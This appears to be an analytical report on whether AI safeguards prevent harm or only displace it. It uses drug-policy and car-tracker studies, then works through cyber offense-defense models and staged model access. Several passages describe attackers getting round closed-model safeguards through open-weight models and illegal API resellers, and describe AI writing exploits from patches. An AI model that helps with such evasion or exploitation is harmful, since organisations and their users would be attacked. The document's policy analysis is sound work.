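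In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared US states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before the drug's 2010 reformulation, which ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most misuse. They did, starting in the year after the reformulation, although before 2010 a state's OxyContin misuse had almost no correlation with its heroin deaths.

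Alpert and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse due to the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly three extra deaths a year for every 1,000 people who no longer misused OxyContin. Extrapolated to the whole country, the estimate implies that the new pill caused up to 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The researchers found no net change in total overdose deaths.

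One objection is that heroin use had started to rise before 2010, so something else may have driven the epidemic. Alpert and colleagues saw a slight increase in deaths from 2007 but pointed out that this does not explain the abrupt change in 2010. To check whether other policies could account for the result, they left out Florida, which had cracked down on clinics that prescribed opioids freely, and found little difference. The rise in heroin deaths also tracked earlier misuse of OxyContin, not misuse of painkillers in general.

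Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly data to date the change more precisely. Purdue had given no public notice, so users had little chance to adjust in advance. The researchers estimated that the most likely turning point in heroin deaths was September 2010, the month after the switch. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a similar downturn in use at that time. Evans and colleagues concluded that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death, which means that *s* × *q* in the formula was about 1.

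That does not require everyone to have switched. Alpert and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users, 33 percent of whom said they had replaced it with other drugs. Of those, 70 percent had moved to heroin, or about 23 percent of the whole sample. Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, so modest switching could cancel out the lives saved. Death records alone can give only the product *s* × *q*, so they cannot distinguish a small group of switchers at very high risk from a larger group at lower risk. Admissions for heroin treatment rose far more than deaths, which suggests that many people switched.

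The one-for-one replacement is less certain than the rise in heroin deaths. Deaths from prescription opioids had already been rising faster in the states with more OxyContin misuse, so it is hard to estimate how many there would have been without the new pill. Alpert and colleagues could not statistically rule out that the new pill had no effect on those deaths.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the data to 2017 and found that a state whose earlier misuse rate was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people that year because of the new pill. Alpert had raised the possibility, in a research summary from the American Economic Association, that the pill might help in the long run by reducing the number of people who became addicted. But first-time admissions for heroin treatment had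 also risen, so there was no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent.

Powell and Pacula think dealers responded to the larger number of customers for illegal opioids by looking for cheaper products, and began mixing fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, into what they sold as heroin. Deaths involving cocaine together with synthetic opioids also rose. By 2017 the harm caused by the restriction was larger than the harm it prevented. Measuring *q* in 2011 would have missed this, because the substitute became more dangerous after people moved to it.

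### Hidden and visible protection

Car trackers offer a cleaner comparison, because similar devices had different effects on car owners who did not have one. LoJack is a radio transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has LoJack, so thieves cannot pick out the unprotected cars. They can only steal fewer cars or go where fewer cars have trackers.

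Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities, and less in the rest of the state, when LoJack, a hidden car tracker, was introduced. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so there was little sign that car thieves had switched to them. Because thieves cannot see the tracker, a car that has one is no less likely to be stolen than other cars, and owners share the benefit of every theft it deters. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. They contrasted LoJack with visible precautions such as deadbolt locks, which may send a burglar to the house next door.

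In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack trackers in certain new models in some states, and the public knew which models had them. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft fell by 48 percent for the protected cars, but 18 percent of that reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states where they had no tracker. This means *s* × *q* was 0.18, and the net effect was the same as a 39 percent fall in the risk of theft with no displacement. An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, attributes the harm to other owners to thieves' ability to tell which cars had the device.

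The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility. But the result is what one would expect if thieves switch to unprotected cars when they can tell which cars have trackers. Even the visible tracker prevented far more theft than it moved elsewhere.

| Restriction | Best available substitute | Displaced harm per unit prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trackers, US | Another car, which might also have a tracker | Below zero, since unprotected owners also benefited |
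| Visible trackers, Mexico | The same model in another state | 0.18 |
| New OxyContin pill, first few years | Heroin | About 1 |
| New OxyContin pill, by 2017 | Heroin and drugs containing fentanyl | Above 1 |

### What makes misuse move

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how good and how available the substitute was. Heroin was cheap, had a similar effect and was already on sale. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose most in the states that had both high oxycodone use and many heroin deaths before 2010. Dealers there could serve new customers immediately. A Mexican car thief had to go to another state, and that obstacle was enough to prevent most of the displacement.

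Whether blocked misuse moves also depends on how committed the person is. Someone dependent on opioids will go to great trouble to get them, and in the survey only 3 percent said they had stopped abusing drugs altogether. A state-backed hacking group with a particular target probably resembles the dependent drug user. A teenager who asks an image model for a fake nude of a classmate may be closer to the person trying car doors, and a refusal might be enough to stop them. The same safeguard could therefore have a low *s* for one kind of harm and a high *s* for another.

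Most AI safeguards are visible to users. A user who is refused knows at once that this model won't help, and can find out in minutes whether another will. Hidden monitoring is closer to the hidden tracker, as long as users believe that any service they try might have it. But nobody can impose monitoring on an open-weight model that runs on a criminal's own computer. Criminals know this, so they can tell the protected models from the unprotected ones, as the Mexican thieves could.

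Protecting many models at once would also leave misusers with fewer alternatives. A user blocked by one company's safeguard can switch to another company's closed model, but if every company adds the safeguard, only open-weight models, stolen or resold access, and methods that don't need AI remain. An estimate of *s* for one developer's safeguard therefore doesn't apply to an industry-wide rule.

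### What an open-weight model offers a blocked attacker

The best measurements of how well substitute tools perform are for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

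AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, which ranged in difficulty from "technical non-expert" level to a level meant for people with more than ten years' experience. At every level, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

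The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyberattacks even when it was new. On this evidence, *q* is lower for long attacks that a model must carry out alone than for single tasks on which a human can call for help. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

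The open-weight models were also much cheaper:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on a simulated network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | About $85 | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Extra runs could raise *q* for attacks in which each target is a new chance of success, such as trying the same known flaws on thousands of companies. They would help much less if the model always gets stuck at the same step. This comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker's actual costs may differ.

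Safeguards did little to limit the open-weight models in these tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what these models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This makes both open and closed models look more capable, and it is unclear whether it biases the comparison between them.

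A lag measured in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The open-weight models of July matched closed models from before those advances. Someone barred from Opus 4.6 could use GLM-5.2 as a close substitute on short tasks, but it was a considerably worse substitute for Mythos. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. The lag may differ for other abilities. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

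The formula can include the lag as displacement in time. Suppose a safeguard on a new closed model blocks a kind of attack that no other tool makes possible, and that every blocked attacker switches as soon as an equally good open-weight model appears. With a lag of 8 months, the midpoint of AISI's earlier range, the safeguard prevents 8/12, or 67 percent, of the first year's harm. With a lag of 5.5 months, the midpoint of the later range, it prevents 46 percent. Once the lag ends, the safeguard prevents no further harm unless defenders have used the time to fix what the attackers would have exploited. These figures are too low if some blocked attackers never switch, and too high if weaker models are good enough for attackers in the meantime, as attackers' choice of tools in late 2026 suggests they often are.

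### Whether banned users actually switch

On 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out an attack with little human direction. Security teams built these frameworks to test their own organisations' defences. The attackers ran them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software send requests to a hosted model, and a reseller passes that access to people without their own accounts.

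CrowdStrike, a security company, is tracking dozens of hacking groups that hand more and more decisions to AI. Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, told a conference in November that older open models such as DeepSeek's had worked well enough for many of the groups. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attackers gave the model only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw.

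Such cases suggest that *q* depends on the victim. None of the weaknesses in the attacks that the NCSC described was new, as Martin (2026) also reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. If an organisation has left a known flaw unfixed for years, an attacker doesn't need the best model to get in, and blocking access to that model would do little to protect the organisation. An older model might be useless against a bank that has fixed every known flaw. A safeguard on a frontier model could then prevent most of the harm to well-defended targets but almost none of the harm to poorly defended ones.

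All this is good evidence that substitutes exist and that criminals use them, but not that a developer's blocks or bans caused those people to switch. The attackers who used DeepSeek may never have tried a closed model. They may have chosen it because it was cheap, because they didn't want a company to see what they were doing, or because their framework came set up for it. Some may use open and closed models for different parts of the same job. The rise since September could also come largely from people who had never attacked anyone before, and they would not count towards *s*.

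The resellers are somewhat better evidence. Someone who pays a criminal for access to a hosted model presumably could not get it as easily, cheaply or anonymously in the normal way, and restrictions may be part of the reason. The purchase also suggests that the free models are not good enough for some purposes. When an attacker goes back to the same model through a reseller, *q* stays close to 1 until the developer notices and closes the account. But neither Johnson nor Martin reports how many attackers bought access this way, or how many of them had already lost an account.

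The missing number, *s*, makes a large difference. If *q* is 0.9, an invented but not unreasonable figure for simple attacks on badly defended targets, the safeguard prevents 10 percent of the harm when everyone switches and 82 percent when only 20 percent switch. Removing it would increase the harm by about a ninth in the first case and multiply it by more than five in the second. A developer who argues that its safeguard is pointless because criminals can download something similar has evidence about *q* but is assuming that *s* is close to 1. The opposite mistake is to report the number of banned accounts as the amount of harm prevented, which assumes that *s* is zero.

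Measuring *s* would require following the same people before and after a ban, which no single organisation is well placed to do. A developer can see the account it closes but not what the account's owner does next on a private computer. An investigator called in after an attack may be able to identify the tool, but usually won't know whether the attacker was once a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI. Developers and investigators could learn more by matching their records. Interviews with offenders would also help, as the small survey of OxyContin users did, though offenders have reasons not to answer truthfully.

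Another way is to look for a sudden change in access, as Evans and colleagues did. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for all its customers. Like Purdue's switch, this left users little time to prepare. A researcher could check whether use of open-weight models in attacks jumped in the following days, and whether it jumped most among groups that had relied on Anthropic's models. The number of attacks would be harder to interpret, because the shutdown also took the models away from defenders.

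## How attackers and defenders both gain from the same model

A general release gives attackers and defenders the same model, just as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 took two models away from both. The harm from a release depends on which side gains more from the model, and how soon.

This comparison is called the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war that first described how hard it was to conquer territory. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a ratio of 3, an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences.

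A claim that AI favours attackers or defenders could answer any of three questions:

- Who has the advantage now?
- Who gains more if both sides improve by the same amount?
- Who puts the new tools to use faster?

If everyone became much better at finding flaws, attackers could lose any advantage they have today. Even if defenders gain more from an equal improvement, they could still suffer for a year if attackers improve first.

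### Ten flaws in a program

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio of spending an attacker needs to win often changes as both sides spend more. Even if $3 million is just enough to beat a defender who spends $1 million, $6 million may be too little, or more than enough, to beat one who spends $2 million. For example, a country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because an invader will go around the wall. With twice the budget, it can wall off the whole border. Growth on both sides may therefore help attackers while defences are thin, and defenders once they can cover everything.

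Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who make and use the software. Here the gap in the wall is a flaw that attackers have found and defenders have missed. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. Attackers alone find a particular flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so:

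> chance that attackers hold at least one flaw defenders missed = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Average number of flaws only attackers hold | Chance they hold at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |

Defenders are worst off when *p* is in the middle of its range. At *p* = 0.1, attackers find only one flaw on average, though defenders have probably missed it. At *p* = 0.99, attackers find nearly every flaw, but so do defenders.

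The same model shows how much the speed of adoption matters. If attackers find a share *a* of the 10 flaws and defenders find a share *d*, attackers hold 10 × *a*(1 − *d*) flaws that defenders missed. When both shares are 0.1, that number is 0.9. If both sides improve to 0.5, it rises to 2.5. If only attackers improve, it rises to 4.5, and if only defenders do, it falls to 0.5.

When a model raises the share of flaws that attackers find (*a*) and the share that defenders find (*d*) by the same small amount, it helps attackers whenever *a* + *d* is less than 1, because they gain more flaws that defenders have missed than they lose to defenders. Suppose attackers find 30 percent of flaws, a bank finds 80 percent of its own, and a clinic finds 10 percent. The sum is 1.1 for the bank and 0.4 for the clinic, so the same release could make the bank safer and the clinic less safe.

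Garfinkel and Dafoe state three simplifying assumptions, the first being that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently. If both sides use the same model, they may well find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap favours defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two sides may find different flaws because AI output varies from run to run. The table already assumes independent discovery, so this variation is a reason to doubt that overlap will help defenders, but not to expect worse results for them than the table shows. Research from before language models, though inconclusive, suggested that two searchers seldom found the same flaw.

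The second assumption is that nobody adds new flaws during the period. Real software changes constantly, so defenders reach the safe end of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The third assumption is that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left to find. If the last few flaws are much harder to find than the first, reaching the turning point may take far more effort, although Garfinkel and Dafoe still expect it to occur.

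Some attacks may have no turning point. In a simple model of missile defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 50 percent and there are two interceptors for every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, which is 2.5 out of 10, or 5 out of 20 if both sides double their stocks. Phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password or money, may be more like this than like the search for flaws. If a filter stops 99 percent of fraudulent emails however many arrive, then twice as many get through when criminals send twice as many. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such attacks for later work.

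### What happens when patches arrive late

The ten-flaw model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw the moment they find it, so a flaw that both sides find does no harm. This assumption matters more than the other three.

Suppose instead that defenders fix only half the flaws they find before attackers can use them. At *p* = 0.99, attackers then have about 5 usable flaws on average instead of 0.1, and are almost certain to have at least one. If *h* is the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix in time, the average number of usable flaws is 10 × *p*(1 − *hp*), which peaks at *p* = 1/(2*h*). When *h* is one half or less, this peak is at or beyond *p* = 1, so there is no longer a turning point, and attackers gain whenever both sides get equally better at finding flaws.

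Many organisations install fixes slowly enough for this to matter. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to install a fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The share that patches that quickly could be lower, since some businesses may not follow their policy.

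Two attacks in 2017 show how much harm delays in patching can do. WannaCry, malicious software that locked files for ransom, caused more than $4 billion in losses by spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. Staff at Equifax, a credit reporting agency, began patching a known flaw in a web tool almost immediately and finished within days, but they missed one old application. Two months later, attackers got in through that application and took records on about 148 million Americans.

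Language models can shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. A patch shows which code changed, and a skilled person can work backwards from the change to the flaw. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who had GPT-4 analyse the patches for a flaw in a widely used type of connection software and write code to exploit it. They also report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the software's record of changes. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't give an average time to exploit. The models used are now old, and today's are probably faster.

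A system is exposed from the day a working exploit exists until the day its owner installs the patch:

| Time to install the patch | Exposure if an exploit takes 30 days | Exposure if an exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | 13 days |
| 471 days | 441 days | 470 days |

Faster exploits remove most of the protection that a reasonably prompt organisation had. The hospital's exposure rises by less than 7 percent, because it was already exposed for more than a year. The number of people who find the hospital worth attacking could change more.

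### When attacking or defending is worth the cost

Guo and colleagues set out a simple model of that decision. A target is worth *V*. An attack costs *C_A*, a defence costs *C_D*, and an attack on the defended target succeeds with probability *p*. A successful attacker gains the whole value and the owner loses it. An attack makes money on average if *pV* is greater than *C_A*:

> attack pays if *p* > *C_A* / *V*

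If the target is worth $1 million and an attack costs $20,000, attacking pays when the chance of success is above 2 percent.

For the defender, Guo and colleagues compare the expected loss plus the cost of defence with the loss of the whole target. Defence pays if *pV* + *C_D* < *V*, which gives *p* < 1 − *C_D*/*V*. By this test, a $100,000 defence is worth buying as long as it keeps the attacker's chance of success below 90 percent. But the test assumes that an undefended target is certain to be lost, and many undefended companies go years without a serious attack. If *u* is the chance of losing the target without the defence, and *p* now also allows for the chance that no attack comes:

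> defence pays if *pV* + *C_D* < *uV*, or *p* < *u* − *C_D* / *V*

With *u* at 15 percent, the same $100,000 defence has to lower the chance of loss below 5 percent to save more than it costs. If it only lowers the chance to 8 percent, it saves $70,000 on average. Declining to buy it may then be sensible for the company, though not for the customers whose data it holds.

Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They argue that an extra dollar spent by an attacker will at first raise the attacker's chance of success, *p*, by more than an extra dollar spent by a defender lowers it, so *p* will rise as both spend more. Some defenders may then enter what the paper calls the withdrawal zone and give up. The paper misprints the condition for this zone as *p* < 1 − *C_D*/*V*, but its own derivation gives *p* > 1 − *C_D*/*V*.

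Even with the sign corrected, the prediction is incomplete, because the attacks that raise *p* also raise *u*. Suppose AI makes attacks so common that an undefended company's chance of loss rises from 15 to 40 percent. The $100,000 defence is then worth buying if it brings the chance below 30 percent, which is much easier than reaching the 5 percent required before. Defenders withdraw only if AI narrows the gap between *u* and *p*, for example by making attackers so skilled that the defence hardly reduces the chance of loss. If AI mostly produces more ordinary attacks, the gap will probably widen and defenders will have reason to spend more.

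The argument for an early advantage to attackers is mainly that mistakes harm them less than they harm defenders. An attacker whose AI-written code fails can try again or choose another victim, but a faulty AI-written patch may shut down a hospital's records system, so defenders have to test it first. Most defensive tools also have offensive uses. Attackers can use software that tests a company's network for weaknesses to find a way in, and an agent that installs patches could install malicious programs.

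Guo and colleagues think the balance may later shift towards defenders, who can get early access to new models and use AI to write software that is mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. Large organisations also have far more computing power and expertise than most criminals. In 2025 they found that most AI-driven attacks on software had occurred only in research, whereas AI-driven attacks on people, such as phishing, were already widespread. The attacks that Britain's NCSC described in November 2026 suggest that the finding about software is out of date.

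### Companies that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone apply similar reasoning to what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. Many have avoided serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If an attack costs $20,000 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, only targets worth more than $400,000 are profitable. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, that threshold falls to $40,000 and many small companies become worth attacking.

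They expect attacks to cost less because AI can do work that used to need a person at each step, and can coach people who could not have carried out an attack before. They also think AI will remove some of the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify attackers, so the risk of arrest will deter fewer people.

In their view, asking whether AI favours attack or defence overlooks the problem these organisations face, because it assumes that defenders will invest more as the threat grows, as a large technology company would. In the ten-flaw model, a trailing-edge organisation stays at 0.1 while its attackers move to 0.5.

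AI can help these organisations in some ways. It could keep an up-to-date list of every machine and program a company runs, which might have revealed the application that Equifax forgot. It can also review new code cheaply and look for suspicious activity on a network. But writing patches faster would not help much, because software makers already write most of them in time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero days, found that makers met its deadline, including extensions, for 96.9 percent of the flaws it reported. Companies take longer to install the patches, because each has its own mixture of old systems in which a patch might break something.

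Companies often increase their security spending after a successful attack. Murphy and Stone warn that if many are attacked at once, they will compete for the same scarce experts, and replacing old systems can take years. So defenders may eventually respond on a large scale but do little to reduce harm in the first year after a release.

This argument rests on incentives and past cases, and Murphy and Stone do not measure how many more attacks such organisations will face. The argument fits the NCSC's later account of attacks on well-known weaknesses. It also makes an economy-wide average of the balance between attackers and defenders less useful, since a model could help the best-defended companies and harm far more poorly defended ones.

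### Nine models of cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on the attackers' side. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and calculated each as:

> yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

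Because the factors multiply, modest changes can add up. If AI raised each one by 20 percent, harm would rise by 107 percent.

The researchers first used reports of past attacks to estimate each factor as if AI gave attackers no real help. They divided most attacks into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines, and multiplied the chances of success at each step. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular test problems. These came from Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

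Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. For the other eight models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. A simulation drew repeatedly from the range of estimates to produce a distribution of total harm.

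Seven of the nine models showed more harm with the AI available in late 2025 than without it, and phishing by amateurs rose the most. Harm fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. For these two, Claude mentioned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Claude also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which had allowed for a small chance of very high values, and this difference in ranges lowers the average by itself. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI made such attacks less harmful.

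The increases may be too small for a related reason. For the one model that both human experts and Claude assessed, the experts predicted a much larger rise in harm than Claude did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The experts and Claude gave similar probabilities of success but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. Those quantities depend on how people respond to a new tool, and no benchmark of hacking skill measures them directly.

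This partial-equilibrium analysis allows for more attackers and more frequent attacks, but assumes that defenders don't patch faster or buy better security in response. Murray and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI sooner, which is more convincing for the first few months than for later years. They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no effective safeguards.

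These results compare against a world with no useful AI, so they do not measure the marginal risk of one more release. A developer could better estimate that risk by using the same model to compare two levels of AI capability, with the lower level representing existing tools. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and hope experts will instead use them to find out where they disagree.

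### Why biology may be different

Publishing a scientific result, like releasing a model, makes it available both to people who would misuse it and to people who would guard against misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publication helps defenders more than attackers. They say the answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside science would have discovered the knowledge anyway, and they expect it to differ between fields.

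There is often a good case for publishing a software flaw, because its maker can usually fix it and attackers may already know about it. If there is an 80 percent chance that attackers already know, there is only a 20 percent chance that they learn about the flaw from its publication, while defenders who did not know about it can start work on it either way. The case for publishing is weaker if the maker has gone out of business or nobody can update the affected device.

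With a dangerous pathogen, the first factor is much less favourable. A vaccine or drug may be possible, but someone has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute it. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, even if many owners are slow to install it. Defenders also can't protect people in advance against every pathogen that someone might create, although they might eventually find every flaw in a fixed program. Garfinkel and Dafoe's reason for expecting defenders to benefit in the end therefore may not apply, and they leave attacks with pathogens to future research.

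Some defences, such as good ventilation, protective masks and early detection of outbreaks, work against many pathogens at once. But a model cannot install ventilation, so giving defenders access to the model would not help them much in the short term.

Attackers also face physical limits in biology. As Murphy and Stone point out, making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. A model that gives excellent biological advice may lead to few additional attacks if most people who want to misuse it can't do the laboratory work. But the possible harm is so much greater in biology that a 9 percent chance of an engineered pandemic would be unacceptable, even though a 9 percent chance that attackers hold one unknown flaw would be acceptable for most software.

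These differences affect what an assessor can safely leave out. In cybersecurity, defenders who patch quickly could change the harm from a release within weeks, so an estimate that assumes their behavior stays fixed may soon be wrong. In biology, defenders are likely to take much longer to respond, so a first-year estimate that ignores their response would probably be more accurate.

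## Giving defenders access before attackers

Software defenders can respond to a new model within weeks, so a developer can try to give them those weeks before attackers get it. This is called staged access, and it means releasing a model to chosen users, usually defenders, before its general release. Assessing the model in isolation gives no reason to do this, because the model finds the same flaws, writes the same exploits and gets the same test scores whoever has it first. Any benefit depends on what defenders fix during their head start and what attackers can still do when it ends.

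In staged release, unlike staged access, everyone gets a weaker version first. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, a case Shevlane examined in his doctoral thesis at Oxford.

### A race between two pipelines

The game in *The Oracle's Gambit* turns the length of the head start into a choice. Each round lasts a week, and the game has four parts:

1. The developer commits to a window during which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks.
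2. Every week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week.
3. After the patch ships, users take nine weeks to install it everywhere, and attacks do less damage as more of them install it. An attacker without an exploit can now study the patch and work back to the flaw.
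4. The developer compares the defender's losses under each window, adds a cost for every week of delay, and picks the best total.

The researchers solve the game backwards. Neither side has to plan beyond the last week, so each side's best action in that week depends only on how far both have got. Once the researchers know what every possible position is worth in week 48, they can work out the best actions in week 47, and so on back to the start. They repeat this for every window the developer could choose. The developer commits to a window first and the two sides then respond, which makes this what game theorists call a Stackelberg game.

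How fast each side moves depends on its AI model. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the panel of language models that supplied the estimates gave an attacker a 31 percent chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26 percent chance of turning it into an exploit. That makes 3.2 + 3.8, or about 7 weeks. The same sum for other models, with a single flaw and no copying from patches, gives:

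| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

If the attacker and the defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready three weeks before the patch ships. The patch ships first if the attacker has only Opus 4.6.

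When both sides had the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changed, rising from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is the damage from one week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. Attacks therefore did less damage on average, probably because more users had installed the patch by the time an attack came. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. This one-generation lead improved the defender's welfare by more than six times as much as moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview.

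When an attacker and a defender compete over two flaws, the developer's best early-access window for the defender is 24 weeks. This window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release.

### How firm the 168 days are

In the ten-flaw model above, defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it, so better AI eventually helps them. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, AI speeds up everything except installing the patch. If both sides have Mythos Preview, attackers have a working exploit in week 7, but the last users don't install the patch until around week 19. Faster models bring the exploit forward by more than they bring forward the last installation, so users are exposed for longer. Giving defenders a head start makes up for this.

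The attacker's shorter pipeline is only part of the explanation, though *The Oracle's Gambit* emphasizes it most. The panel estimates that a defender with GPT-4o or o4-mini ships the patch before an attacker with the same model has an exploit. The order changes because the panel thinks exploit-writing has improved the most in relative terms, from a 4 percent chance of success per week to 26 percent, while patch-writing went from 9 to 31 percent. If the panel overestimates the improvement in exploit-writing, a head start helps defenders less.

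GPT-5.1 simulated the panel's five experts, who ranged from a malware specialist to a compliance officer. The researchers varied the estimates within the range of the panel's disagreement, and some head start was still the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the draws for each new model. But five experts simulated by one language model could easily share a mistake, which this check would not reveal.

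The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. It falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two, and the game cannot handle thousands of flaws. It also depends on the loss from each week of delay. The researchers had no public data on this loss, so they set it at 0.05, within a range where an intermediate window is best. At that rate, a 24-week delay causes a loss of 1.2, about a third of what the defender gains. A higher rate shortens the window and can remove it altogether. The researchers present the result as a strategy rather than a precise duration.

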